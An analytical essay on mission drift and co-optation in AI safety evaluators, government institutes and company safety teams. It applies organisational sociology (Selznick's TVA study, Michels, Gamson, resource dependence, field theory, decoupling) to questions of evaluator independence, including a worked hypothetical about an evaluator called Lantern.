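# Mission drift in AI safety organisations that work with governments and companies

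## What mission drift is and which organisations it concerns

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organisation's actual priorities away from its stated purpose, whether or not anyone rewrites that purpose. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh*, find that the term appears mostly in research on social enterprises, which try to solve social problems by commercial means. The usual example is microfinance, the lending of small sums to poor people. Some lenders continued to say they served the poor while their loans grew larger, and larger loans tend to go to wealthier customers.

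AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, up to and including people losing control of it. Organisations can seldom do this work alone, because a handful of companies own the most capable models and the computing power to run them, and only governments can oblige those companies to do anything. So people who set out to check powerful institutions end up working with them, and sometimes depending on their money. Critics fear that these institutions will absorb and neutralise the organisations, which sociologists call co-optation. An organisation's goals might change, or they might stay the same while it loses the freedom to pursue them or to report what it finds.

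### Drift, revision, new methods and hypocrisy

Grimes and his co-authors define drift as a perceived break between what an organisation does and its image, meaning what outsiders take to be central and distinctive about it. That definition works badly where outsiders see little. An evaluator under a confidentiality agreement could abandon half its work without outsiders noticing, and a company with a poor reputation could be accused of drift without having changed anything. A definition based on actual priorities (what staff work on, what the organisation spends money on, and what it publishes or holds back) is harder to apply because those priorities are harder to observe, but they are what affects safety. Grimes and his co-authors also point out that drift need not do harm, which is true under either definition. An organisation that never departs from its old pattern may fail to adapt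 when circumstances change.

Mission drift differs from an open revision of the mission, though people often confuse the two. *Mission Change in Nonprofit Organizations*, a reference entry, even lists "mission drift" as a synonym for mission change. An announced revision gives donors, staff and critics a text and a date to object to. For example, in November 2024 nine countries and the European Union set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Now renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), it explains in its guidance on evaluation that it has "re-focused" on the science behind AI evaluations. Dropping "safety" from the name was an open revision, whether or not one likes it. But if an organisation's priorities changed first and the new wording followed two years later, it drifted, even though it eventually revised its mission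 openly.

A change of method under the same mission can also look like drift from outside. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, began by asking whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and copy itself across the internet. By March 2024, TIME reported, it had broadened this question to whether models could act autonomously at all. Today METR also investigates incidents and studies whether AI agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice. The topics of its projects have changed a lot, but the projects all still serve METR's stated purpose of publishing evidence about AI's capabilities and risks so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes.

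If the founders never meant what they wrote, the organisation has been hypocritical from the start and has not drifted, though the gap between its words and conduct may be as wide as in any case of drift. *From mission drift to practice drift* defines drift by intention, as "unintended, unnoticed and unwanted" by the people inside. Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) lean towards the same view in *Anchors Aweigh?*, a reply to Grimes and his co-authors. They point out that earlier research treated drift as slow and unintentional, and object that counting deliberate moves blurs drift into ordinary strategic change.

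Intention is a poor test for separating drift from hypocrisy, because outsiders can rarely establish it. It also excuses leaders who quietly decide to drop a purpose but leave the old statement on the website. A better test is whether the organisation once acted on its purpose for a period, ideally to its own disadvantage, for example by refusing a contract or delaying a product.

### Four kinds of organisation

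An AI developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Some developers began with a safety mission. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and gave AI safety as their reason. Developers need capital and computing power on a scale that few suppliers can offer, and Amazon and Google have provided Anthropic with both. Developers also need contracts with paying customers.

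Drift is especially hard to identify in such a company. Varendh-Mansson and her co-authors distinguish organisations with a single mission, organisations that keep several missions in separate units, and organisations that try to merge several missions into one. For the merged kind, they argue, there is "no clear referent for assessing drift". They give the example of a nanotechnology start-up that spends more on basic research, which may be retreating from commerce or investing in it. A developer that sells powerful models to fund safety research and to influence the industry's behaviour is in the same position, because nearly any product launch can be reconciled with its founding statement.

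Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. METR is the best-known example. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 after three years, partly because she thought a neutral body should develop such tests and partly, she told TIME, because she expected to be more effective from outside. Developers give METR access to models and large quantities of free tokens, the units of text in which companies measure model use. METR also receives some money from governments. It lists the AI Security Institute, a British government body, among its funders and has a small contract to advise the European AI Office.

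Government institutes get their budget, mandate and any legal authority from the state, but they still need access to companies' models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the British institute have both tested models before release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments could do most of this kind of work, because it requires sustained access to private information and most states struggle to keep the necessary experts. Many of them work for evaluators outside government, so they have a stake in the answer. NIST (2026) says CAISI does its measurement work "in close concert with industry" and will also advocate for US interests abroad. An institute like this can drift under pressure from companies that might withhold a model, or from politicians who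 might change its instructions.

Safety teams inside companies depend on a single partner, their employer, for salaries, computing power, access and whatever say they have over a release. One example is OpenAI's Preparedness team, which was developing the company's safety tests when TIME interviewed one of its members in 2024. Such teams do much of the safety checking. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes a typical process in which internal teams assess first a model's dangerous capabilities and then its safeguards, and outsiders may add to both stages. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent to give credible assurance on its own. However, insiders can see far more than most outsiders.

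### Five parts of an evaluator's independence

An evaluator can be independent of a developer in some respects but not others, and a single label of "independent" or "not independent" omits these differences. It helps to ask separately who pays the evaluator, who grants it access, who sets the scope of its work, who approves publication, and where its staff come from and go to.

Payment gets the most attention. METR takes no money from AI companies. Barnes once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from AI company employees, so long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR now refuses all gifts from employees of the leading developers. Few evaluators can count on enough philanthropy to do the same. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable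 and insufficient" and proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead.

If the company does pay, the minimum condition is that the fee must not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues think this is too weak, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to lead to the next job. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. A specialist evaluator might be unable to stay under that limit because there are so few leading AI developers. An evaluator can also earn money from a developer through another part of its business. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anthropic's first embedded evaluators, who will work inside the company, come from the consulting firm Accenture, which also has an arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other businesses.

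An AI safety organisation can come to depend on a developer for access to its models, even if the developer pays it nothing. NPR reports that METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and the free computing it receives give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". The developer also decides how much access to give and for how long. When METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before release, it could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version.

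Scope is the choice of questions and methods. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, keeps that choice for itself under AEF-1, a voluntary standard from a group of evaluators. But when it tested OpenAI's Astra model in 2026, the two sides agreed on five business days, SecureBio cut its plans to fit, and it then received only four. AEF-1 suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. SecureBio therefore had less control over its methods than it appears to have on paper, because someone else decided how much time it got.

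METR and SecureBio are most usefully compared on what they may publish. METR's early pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic involved no fee for running the evaluations, but they took place under non-disclosure agreements, and METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, but it writes and publishes its own reports. Developers see a draft and may have confidential business information removed, but they may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Judged by payment alone, METR's pilots were more independent, but SecureBio's terms are better for anyone outside the companies who wants to learn the results. These are SecureBio's stated rules, so they are better evidence of what it intends than of what happens in a dispute.

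Staff moves between AI companies and the organisations that evaluate them are the hardest part to regulate. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI and describes having to compete with AI companies for researchers as salaries rise rapidly. Both kinds of work need the same skills, so people will move back and forth. Evaluators may go easy on former colleagues, and those who hope for a job at the company have a reason to be agreeable. Evaluators who used to work there may also know where to look for problems. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions and say lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit. Because there are so few experts, they would let recent employees take on narrow technical tasks within a larger audit.

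### What a claim of drift has to show

Someone who claims that a partnership caused an organisation to drift owes four pieces of evidence.

Showing that an organisation has drifted requires a baseline, meaning a purpose specific enough to depart from and a record of conduct that once fitted it. The baseline is easy to set too high. For example, many people mistook METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude for audits, and METR had to explain that these were informal pilots that offered no meaningful oversight. The organisation's budgets, projects, decisions or publications must then have changed for longer than one bad year. The change must also follow the partnership, or at least the hope of one.

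Finally, there must be reason to think the partner caused the change. This is usually the weakest part of the case, because other things change at the same time. Competition may have pushed the organisation to change. New evidence may have shown that the old worry was misplaced, in which case the organisation should change its priorities. Growth alone can weaken a founding culture as newcomers outnumber the founders. A developer may take a large investment, face a rival's new product and double its staff within the same few months.

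To see how the tests work together, suppose a non-profit evaluator called Lantern has a charter that promises public tests of whether new AI models could help someone do serious harm. In its first two years it publishes ten reports, five on one large developer's models and five on other companies' models. Four reports in each group test for dangerous capabilities. The charter and these reports together provide a sound baseline for judging whether Lantern later drifts.

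Lantern then signs an agreement with the large developer for free computing and early access. Over the next two years it publishes twelve reports, again split evenly. Only three test for dangerous capabilities, and the rest measure how reliably the models do office work. The share of reports that test for dangerous capabilities has fallen from 80 to 25 per cent, and their number from eight to three, so Lantern is doing less of its original work, not just adding new work to it.

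Suppose also that the share held steady until Lantern signed the agreement, then dropped within six months. Had it dropped a year before anyone thought of an agreement, that would largely rule out the partner's influence as the cause. A drop in the last weeks of negotiation could still be due to the partner, since Lantern might have softened its work to win the deal.

On other companies' models, the share of reports that included dangerous-capability tests fell from four in five to three in six, or from 80 to 50 per cent. On the partner's models it fell from four in five to none in six. Competition from another evaluator, or new evidence that the old tests had stopped being informative, should have affected both groups about equally. If such general pressures caused the 30-point fall in the first group, the partnership could account for 50 of the 80 points lost in the second. That estimate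 is rough because there are so few reports, and it may be too low if Lantern also went easier on the other companies in the hope of similar agreements.

Whether Lantern drifted also depends on whether it kept asking to run the dangerous-capability tests on its partner's new models. If it asked every time and the developer refused, Lantern's priorities on those models stayed the same, but it lost control over access and scope. If it stopped asking, it drifted. The published reports would look the same in both cases, so only the correspondence between the two organisations, or the people who wrote it, could show which happened.

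## Co-optation and dependence as explanations of drift

Lantern's staff could have stopped asking to run their old tests without the developer telling them to stop. Sociologists have studied this kind of change for more than a century, mostly in political parties, protest movements and public agencies, and they disagree about what causes it. Some emphasise the influence of outsiders who gain a say in an organisation's decisions, and others emphasise its dependence on suppliers it cannot do without. A third group thinks outsiders matter less than the organisation's own officials, who come to care more about its survival than its purpose.

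### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The classic study of co-optation is Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). It examines the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US federal agency created in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity, make fertiliser and help restore the land in one of the country's poorest regions. According to the Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Tennessee Valley Authority*, erosion had ruined or damaged seven million acres of farmland there, and income per head was 44 per cent of the national average.

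Its leaders also promised to do this in an unusual way, which they called working at the grass roots. Staff would make decisions in the valley instead of in Washington and act through local institutions, with local people taking part. Selznick did fieldwork inside the agency in 1942 and 1943 to find out what this promise meant in practice.

In farming, "local institutions" meant the land-grant colleges, public colleges founded with grants of federal land. They employed advisers called county agents, who worked directly with farmers. *Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA)*, an encyclopedia entry, lists the president of one of these colleges, Harcourt Morgan of the University of Tennessee, among the TVA's first three directors. The directors soon divided the work, and Harcourt Morgan took agriculture. The TVA then paid the colleges to run much of its farm programme, and county agents helped choose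 the farms that would try out its fertilisers. Many of the agency's own agricultural staff shared the colleges' outlook and argued their case inside the TVA. The colleges also brought an ally, the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mostly represented better-off farmers.

Selznick traced several changes of policy to this arrangement. The clearest concerned the land around the new reservoirs, where the TVA at first bought a wide strip of shore to keep in public ownership. By the TVA's own account, its board described this land to Congress in 1936 as "a protective belt" and called permanent control of it critical. The agricultural staff disliked taking farmland out of private hands. Within about a decade, the agency was buying little more land than the reservoirs needed.

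The TVA also took the colleges' side against other federal bodies. The Soil Conservation Service wanted farmers to form conservation districts, which would have let them get help without going through the county agents. The TVA kept the service at a distance, and around 1950 neither the TVA nor the colleges were yet promoting the districts. Selznick found similar hostility towards the Farm Security Administration, which lent money to poor farmers and tenants. The fertiliser programme disproportionately benefited farmers who were already doing well, and the TVA largely passed over the Black land-grant colleges.

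Selznick thought the TVA got valuable local support from the colleges and the Farm Bureau in return. It needed that support because private electricity companies were fighting it in the courts and in Congress. In effect, the agency gave up control of its farm programme to protect its electricity programme.

### Formal and informal co-optation

Selznick drew on this case to define co-optation as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policymaking "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz, 1964, *Philip Selznick*). He then distinguished two forms of co-optation, which are easy to confuse because "participation" describes both.

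Informal co-optation is a real but hidden sharing of power, and the colleges gained power this way. *Dusty Books?* (Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer, 2018) explains that the sharing had to be hidden because people would have thought it improper for a public agency to yield to such pressure. Formal co-optation gives people a visible role without power. They share what Selznick called the "public symbols or administrative burdens" of authority, while somebody else makes the decisions. The TVA's farmers' associations were largely of this kind. By 1949 they served all but 10 of the valley's 125 counties, mainly by buying and handling fertiliser. They let the agency reach farmers and show that farmers were taking part, but they set little of its policy.

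This distinction makes membership lists and organisation charts poor evidence of influence. If an AI developer appoints a well-known critic to a safety council that has no vote and never sees an unreleased model, that is formal co-optation. If the head of the company instead telephones the same critic before each release and sometimes delays one as a result, the critic has real power that no document records. A company's largest customer could have the same kind of undocumented power.

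In Selznick's case of co-optation, the TVA, a federal agency with a large budget, absorbed the colleges and came to hold their views on land, tenants and soil. People who use the word today, though, usually mean that a powerful institution absorbs its critics and carries on as before. Absorption alone doesn't show which side will change. A developer that hires its critics may tame them or be changed by them, and an evaluator that puts a former company executive on its board may be the one that changes.

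The weakest point in the original TVA case is the baseline, meaning the goals from which the agency is supposed to have drifted. The encyclopedia entry on the TVA describes its founding Act as exhortation, with vague objectives such as planning and conservation, and adds that Roosevelt gave the directors no clear instructions. This makes it hard to prove that the agency abandoned its original goals. Harcourt Morgan also sat on the board from the beginning, so the colleges look at least as much like founders as like outsiders whom the TVA absorbed later. The reversal on reservoir land is better evidence of drift than the rest, because the board had put its earlier position in writing.

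*Power Plays*, Richard Colignon's historical reanalysis of the same events, explains them by conflict between New Deal factions and the domination of some by others. On this view, some people inside the TVA won and others lost, rather than the TVA adapting to its surroundings as a single body. Betz reports a related complaint, that Selznick wrote about organisations as if they were real things with their own identity. I think Colignon's explanation is often the more useful one for AI companies, where a safety team might keep all its original convictions but lose the argument to the people who run sales.

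Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends beyond the TVA. O'Toole and Meier (2004), in *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, argue that a public organisation's partners can bias what it does. They tested this on five years of performance data from about 500 Texas school districts. Contact between the districts' managers and outside groups was associated with better results, but mainly for pupils who were already advantaged. This resembles what happened to the TVA's fertiliser. But it is a correlation, and managers in districts with many well-off families may find it easier to build outside contacts.

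### Drift without a partner

An organisation can also drift without a partner. Robert Michels, a German sociologist, made the best-known argument for this in *Political Parties* (1911). He studied Europe's socialist parties, especially the German Social Democrats, because they were more committed to democracy than anyone else. He reasoned that if even they came to be controlled by a few leaders, other organisations could hardly avoid this.

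Michels argued that a party with hundreds of thousands of members cannot decide everything in meetings, so it elects delegates, who become full-time officials. The officials learn law, finance and public speaking, and they control the party's newspapers and funds. Most ordinary members have jobs to go to and stop attending, and many are grateful that somebody else does the work. Because the officials would lose their salary and social position if the state banned the party or the members voted them out, they become cautious and start to treat the party's survival as the goal. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

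That sequence can happen without a rich outsider. An AI safety non-profit that grows from 5 people to 80 has a payroll to meet every month, and its directors might avoid conflict with an AI developer even if they had never taken anything from one.

*Union Democracy* (1956), by Lipset, Trow and Coleman, describes an exception to Michels's iron law of oligarchy: an American printers' union in which two organised parties competed for office and regularly replaced each other. They thought such cases were rare, but this one was enough to show that large organisations with paid officials do not inevitably become oligarchies.

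In a 1966 article on how movement organisations grow, decay and change, Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash accepted that Michels had described a real path but denied that it was the only one. Movement organisations also split, merge, become more radical or disappear. Which of these happens depends on observable conditions, such as how hard an organisation is to join, whether supporters stay for the cause or for pay and companionship, and whether rivals compete for the same supporters. An organisation that is hard to join and demands a lot of its members should be less likely to soften its goals, partly because its members would object.

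Researchers later tested nine of Zald and Ash's propositions against two small American anti-pornography campaigns. Most of the propositions held, and the exceptions concerned the leaders' outlook, how specific the goals were and what members gained from taking part. Although two campaigns are a very small sample, the result suggests asking whether a safety organisation's best people would leave if it became more timid. If they would, its leaders have a reason to hold firm that does not depend on their own courage.

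### Acceptance and new advantages

William Gamson gave co-optation a narrower meaning that outsiders can check. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he studied 53 American groups that had challenged people in power between 1800 and 1945. He examined whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative, for example by negotiating with it, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages of the kind it had demanded. These two criteria give four possible outcomes.

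| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| No acceptance | Pre-emption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Co-optation, in Gamson's sense, is acceptance without new advantages, and it was the rarest of his four outcomes. Of the 25 groups that won acceptance, 20 also won at least some of what they wanted, so acceptance is weak evidence that a group has been neutralised. The figures do not show that acceptance helps, since a strong group may win both acceptance and concessions. New advantages can also be harder to see in AI safety than they were for some of Gamson's groups. Trade union members could tell whether their wages had gone up, but the public, whom an AI evaluator is meant to serve, has no comparably easy way to tell whether a model has become less dangerous.

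Pre-emption can advance a safety organisation's mission without benefiting the organisation. If a developer adopts an evaluator's tests in full and delays a release because of the results, but refuses ever to speak to the evaluator, the evaluator has achieved its purpose without getting a contract or credit. If its directors regard this as a defeat, the organisation's survival has probably become their goal, as Michels would have predicted.

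### Power through dependence

Richard Emerson, a sociologist, supplied what Selznick's account lacks, a way to say beforehand who is likely to yield. In a 1962 article he argued that power comes from the other side's dependence. One party, A, depends more on another, B, the more it wants something B controls, and less the more easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. Emerson wrote the relation as an equation:

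P(B over A) = D(A on B)

B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. Each side has some power, and the side that depends less has the advantage. The equation can only rank power, because there is no unit for measuring dependence.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied this idea to whole organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that a supplier's power rises with the importance of the resource, the supplier's discretion over who gets it and how they use it, and the lack of alternatives. They divided importance into the size of the exchange and how badly the organisation would manage without the resource. An office, for example, spends little of its budget on electricity but cannot work without it.

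In AI, for example, an evaluator might have a budget of $4 million a year, with $100,000 from each of 40 donors. It publishes 12 reports a year on unreleased models, three on each of the four companies that can grant access to them. On paper it looks very independent, since it takes no money from any company.

If one donor objects to a report and leaves, the evaluator loses 2.5 per cent of its income and can look for another donor or delay a hire. If one company objects and withdraws access, the evaluator loses three of its 12 reports, or 25 per cent. Neither donors nor the other three companies can replace those reports, because only the company that developed an unreleased model can grant access to it.

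Discretion widens the difference, because a donor who has signed a three-year grant cannot easily take it back, whereas a company can decide again with every model whether to grant access. A company can also affect the evaluator's income without ever having paid it anything. Suppose 12 of the 40 donors give because the evaluator covers every leading company. If one company shuts it out and those 12 leave, the evaluator loses $1.2 million, or 30 per cent of its budget. Its accounts would not have shown this risk, because they do not record free access as income. METR describes the same kind of dependence when it discloses that access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

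The companies may also need the evaluator. If large customers insist on an outside test and only three evaluators have the staff to run one, a company that drives one away has only two left. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) pointed out that earlier work had not separated the imbalance of power between two organisations from the total amount they depend on each other. An evaluator and a developer can have equal power and still need each other badly. Both may then prefer to avoid a quarrel, which could harm the public.

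Emerson listed four ways in which a weaker party can improve its position. It can want the resource less, find another source, join with others in the same position, or offer the stronger party recognition that it values. An evaluator could reduce its need for access by studying questions that don't require it, or find another source of access by testing models after release, although that is too late to affect the decision to release. Evaluators could join together by refusing to work below a common minimum standard, as AEF-1 might eventually allow them to. Offering recognition is dangerous for an evaluator, because the recognition it has to offer is a good report. A government could change the relationship more than any of these by requiring companies to grant access, since that would remove most of the companies' discretion.

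### Hindsight, influence and what would refute each account

Critics of co-optation theory object that people usually diagnose co-optation after the fact. Almost every organisation that has changed its position has an adviser, donor or board member whom someone can blame. If an evaluator softens its position after signing an agreement, people can call that co-optation, and if it doesn't, a determined critic of the evaluator can say that it hasn't softened yet. Used this way, the theory fits any outcome and so can't predict whether an organisation will drift.

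It is also hard to say which side made the concession. Suppose an evaluator agrees to show a developer its reports 30 days before publication, and in exchange the developer agrees not to release a model until the tests are finished. A critic would call the early access capture, while the evaluator's director would call the delayed release influence, and both descriptions would be accurate.

Defenders of the theory can fairly answer the complaint about hindsight by noting that historians explain most things after the event. This does no harm if the explanation implies further facts that someone can check. Selznick, for example, could check who had argued for the new land policy, what they had argued earlier and when the board gave in. The complaint applies even less to resource dependence, because an observer can list an organisation's suppliers and alternatives before anything has happened.

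Defenders of partnerships also argue that organisations must make concessions to get anything done. The TVA's leaders could have said that they had no county agents of their own, and that the electricity companies might have destroyed the agency if it had no friends in the valley. This could well be true. But the argument justifies a concession only if the concession achieved something, and directors are badly placed to judge that once their jobs depend on the answer. They would do better to write down, before they sign, what they expect to gain and which concessions they would refuse, so that others can compare the list with what happened two years later. This is close to Gamson's test, with the organisation's own demands as the standard. The two sides could still disagree about whether the concessions achieved anything, since the developer might have delayed the release anyway, but neither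 could choose the standard afterwards.

Each account must also be falsifiable. Informal co-optation fails as an explanation if the policy changed before the absorbed party had any influence, or if policies that party cared nothing about changed in the same direction. Selznick's case meets this standard fairly well, because the TVA's land and farm policies moved towards the colleges' views while its electricity programme did not move towards those of the private companies. A charge of formal co-optation fails if the people said to hold seats without power block a decision that the leaders wanted.

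Michels's iron law predicts that evaluators of the same size and age will drift about equally, whether or not they have partners. If those without partners keep to their purpose and those with partners don't, the law cannot explain the difference. Zald and Ash's theory is harder to refute as a whole because it allows for so many outcomes, but its individual propositions can fail. One of them would be doubtful if organisations that were hard to join softened their goals as readily as those that accepted anyone. Gamson's categories are definitions, so no observation could refute them, but an accusation of co-optation in his sense is false if the group won new advantages of the kind it had demanded.

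Open-weight models offer a good test of the resource dependence explanation. Their developers publish the model files, so evaluators can test them without anyone's permission. If dependence shapes what evaluators report, they should be harsher on these models than on equally dangerous ones they can reach only through a company, and the gap should shrink wherever a law compels access. If there is no gap, either the theory is wrong about evaluators or something else protects them, perhaps professional standards. The comparison would have to allow for real differences in safety, since a company that keeps its model on its own servers can add safeguards that users cannot remove. Researchers could do this by checking each report against the faults that users and other researchers find after release. If the theory is right, an evaluator's reports should omit more of the faults it could have found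 when they cover companies it depends on.

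## Field theories and what they predict differently

Co-optation and resource dependence both concern an organisation's ties to particular partners. But an evaluator could also drift from its purpose because of people it has no agreement with, such as rivals it copies, researchers whose respect it wants, or journalists who only call about certain topics. Sociologists study these influences using the idea of a field, a social arena whose members compete for the same rewards under shared rules.

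### Capital, position and autonomy

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu developed this idea in studies of literature, art, universities and science. He compared a field to a game whose players agree that the prize is worth having, even if they agree on little else. What each player can do depends on the resources they bring, which Bourdieu called capital. Economic capital is money and property, cultural capital is knowledge and qualifications, and social capital is useful connections. Any of these becomes symbolic capital when other people treat it as a reason for respect.

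A person's position in a field depends on how much capital they have and what kind. In AI safety, a professor with a long list of respected papers may have about as much influence as an executive with a large computing budget. But the professor gains if the field ranks research by peer review, while the executive gains if it ranks research by the size of the experiments. An argument about method can therefore also be an argument about which kind of capital should count for more. Bourdieu thought that people usually favour what suits their position without calculating it. They acquire a feel for the game, which he called habitus, and what suits them comes to seem natural.

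Every field also has to deal with money and political power from outside. Bourdieu called a field autonomous to the degree that its members' standing depends on the field's own standards, and heteronomous to the degree that their standing depends on outside rewards. In nineteenth-century France, poets who wrote for other poets earned little but had high standing among writers, while popular playwrights earned a lot but had much less literary prestige. In a 1975 article, Bourdieu argued that researchers in an autonomous science can get recognition only from other researchers. Those researchers are also their competitors, so they have good reason to look for mistakes.

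A field can take outside money and remain autonomous if its members translate outside demands into the field's own terms, a process Bourdieu compared to a prism bending light. If a government funded studies of whether AI could help people make biological weapons, researchers in an autonomous field would take up the topic but would still dismiss a badly designed study, however much officials liked its conclusion. In a heteronomous field, the officials' approval could make the author's career.

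In *On Television* (1996), Bourdieu argued that people with the least standing among their peers are the readiest to bring outside powers into a field, because they have the most to gain. If he was right, drift among AI evaluators should start with those whose technical work other researchers respect least, even when every evaluator has the same agreement with the same company. A test of this would have to hold the agreements constant, because a respected evaluator can probably demand better terms.

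### Think tanks and their four audiences

Thomas Medvetz, an American sociologist, used Bourdieu's ideas to study think tanks, the institutes that produce research for policymakers. His paper *Hybrid intellectuals*, which preceded his book *Think Tanks in America* (2012), draws on archives, interviews and a database of policy experts' education and careers. He found that these experts describe their role in the language of four jobs: scholar, policymaker, entrepreneur and journalist.

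A think tank draws on all four worlds. Academic credentials make it look rigorous, political contacts make it useful, business provides money, and press coverage persuades donors and politicians that it matters. On Think Tanks, a website about policy research, calls this a "balancing act". Too much of one kind of support can undermine the others. An institute that relies on a single industrial donor looks like a lobbyist, and one that publishes only in academic journals looks like a university department. The demands also conflict in daily work. Crooked Timber's *Think Tank Sociology* (2008), a commentary on Medvetz's early work, gives the example of aggressive self-promotion, which policy entrepreneurs need but scholars tend to distrust.

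In a passage from the book quoted in On Think Tanks' *Book Review* (2014), Medvetz concludes that all think tanks need political recognition, funding and media attention, and that this limits their ability to ask original questions or make recommendations that donors and politicians would dislike. He was harsher in a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network (2012), where he wrote that policy experts "become divided against themselves" and that some of their research is pseudo-scientific.

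His example of the Brookings Institution, an old Washington think tank, is less dramatic and perhaps more useful. Columbia Journalism Review's *Received Wisdom* reports that Brookings was once sceptical of the media, but forty years later its fellows appeared on public television's *NewsHour* more than those of any other policy group. Contributing factors included a dip in the endowment, the death of its president, Kermit Gordon, and a much broader shift in Washington's political culture. The growing value of being on television was enough to change Brookings without a television company having to absorb or threaten it.

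An AI evaluator similarly needs researchers to respect its methods, officials to read its reports, donors to pay for them, journalists to notice them, and companies to let it test their models. Even an evaluator that takes no company money might choose a topic because it will interest ministers this year. Such choices would be drift if they gradually replaced the work it was founded to do.

Medvetz made the main qualification himself in *Murky Power* (2012), arguing that organisations which combine resources from different fields can also make new products and claim an important role as go-betweens. A report that a computer scientist trusts and a minister can understand is valuable, and a university department might never write one. His pessimism also depends on a judgement about what think tanks would have written with more independence. That judgement is hard to check, and universities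 are not a fully independent comparison because they have donors too.

### Coercion, imitation and professional norms

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations in the same field become so alike, a tendency they called isomorphism. They saw a paradox in how organisations become more similar even though each changes for what seem to be sensible reasons of its own. They described three ways this happens.

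The coercive route starts with pressure from the state, an organisation that others depend on, or public expectations. For example, a factory installs pollution controls because the law requires them. In AI, an evaluator might adopt a developer's security rules because it cannot otherwise get access to an unreleased model.

Organisations that do not know what works imitate ones that look successful. DiMaggio and Powell gave the example of a public television station that reorganised itself into divisions, as large companies had done. Its executives doubted that this was more efficient, and it duplicated some services, but they thought it would impress the companies they dealt with. Developers' safety frameworks, the published policies on safeguards for more dangerous models, may be another example.

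Professional norms spread through people. If evaluators hire from the same degree courses, fellowships and companies, their staff will arrive with similar ideas of what a good test looks like. This requires no pressure from a partner, and staff may see these shared ideas simply as competence.

DiMaggio and Powell also predicted more imitation among organisations where goals are vague or nobody is sure which methods achieve them, and faster convergence where a field has few organisational models to copy and depends on one source of support. AI safety has most of these features. Researchers disagree about how to show that a model is safe, and a few companies and donors supply much of what the field needs. So a good deal of convergence among AI safety organisations would be unsurprising even if no company had tried to influence them.

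Each route should produce a different pattern of change. A coerced change should appear in all the organisations under the same rule at about the same time, and should weaken if the rule is repealed. A copied change should appear first in an admired organisation and later in its imitators, perhaps with the same wording. A change that came through professional norms should appear as organisations hire people who hold those norms. None of these changes is necessarily drift. If every evaluator replaces a poor test with the same better one, they become more alike and also serve their purpose better.

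Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, objected that this research had become one-sided, because the same mechanisms can also make organisations diverge. For example, a new evaluator that watches METR closely might choose to test something METR does not. Boxenbaum and Jonsson, in *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling*, criticise many researchers for treating similarity as the reason that practices spread, when the original theory treated it as a possible result. If two evaluators have similar publication rules, researchers still have to find out how the rules passed from one to the other, or whether both got them from a shared source, such as the same lawyer.

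### Decoupling

Organisations can also look alike but work differently. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt departments, policies and procedures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they improve the work. Doing so brings support and helps the organisation survive. But the procedures may conflict with the work or with each other. One response is decoupling, in which the organisation keeps the formal policy for outsiders to see while daily work follows other rules.

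How far an organisation can do this depends on how easily outsiders can check its product. Customers and governments can inspect a car and take legal action over a bad one, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. Where results are hard to judge, organisations tend to stress procedure and avoid measuring outcomes. Meyer and Rowan remark that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information about cure rates.

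Tests can reveal dangers in an AI model but cannot prove that there are none. A developer may therefore earn trust by having a safety policy, a safety committee and outside testers, regardless of how much these affect what it releases.

Inspection threatens this arrangement, because an inspector might notice that the policy does not describe the work. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to respond by making inspection a ceremony. A developer could do that by inviting an evaluator in for a few days, when it was too late to change the release, and then announcing that independent experts had tested the model. The evaluator's staff would then have lost their influence without changing their priorities, even if their work was excellent.

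Meyer and Rowan did not think of decoupling as fraud, since people inside the organisation often believe in it and work hard behind the scenes to get good results. Decoupling can even protect a mission. If a new minister tells a government institute to promote economic growth, its director might add a chapter on growth to the annual report and let the researchers keep testing for dangerous capabilities. The institute's official purpose would change but its actual priorities would not, which is the opposite of the usual complaint about mission drift.

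A gap between policy and conduct is evidence of drift only if the two once matched. The gap is also easy to miss if, as Meyer and Rowan expected, organisations in one industry have similar formal structures but quite different practices. Among five developers with nearly identical safety policies, one might follow its policy strictly while engineers at another have never read theirs.

### Incumbents, challengers and governance units

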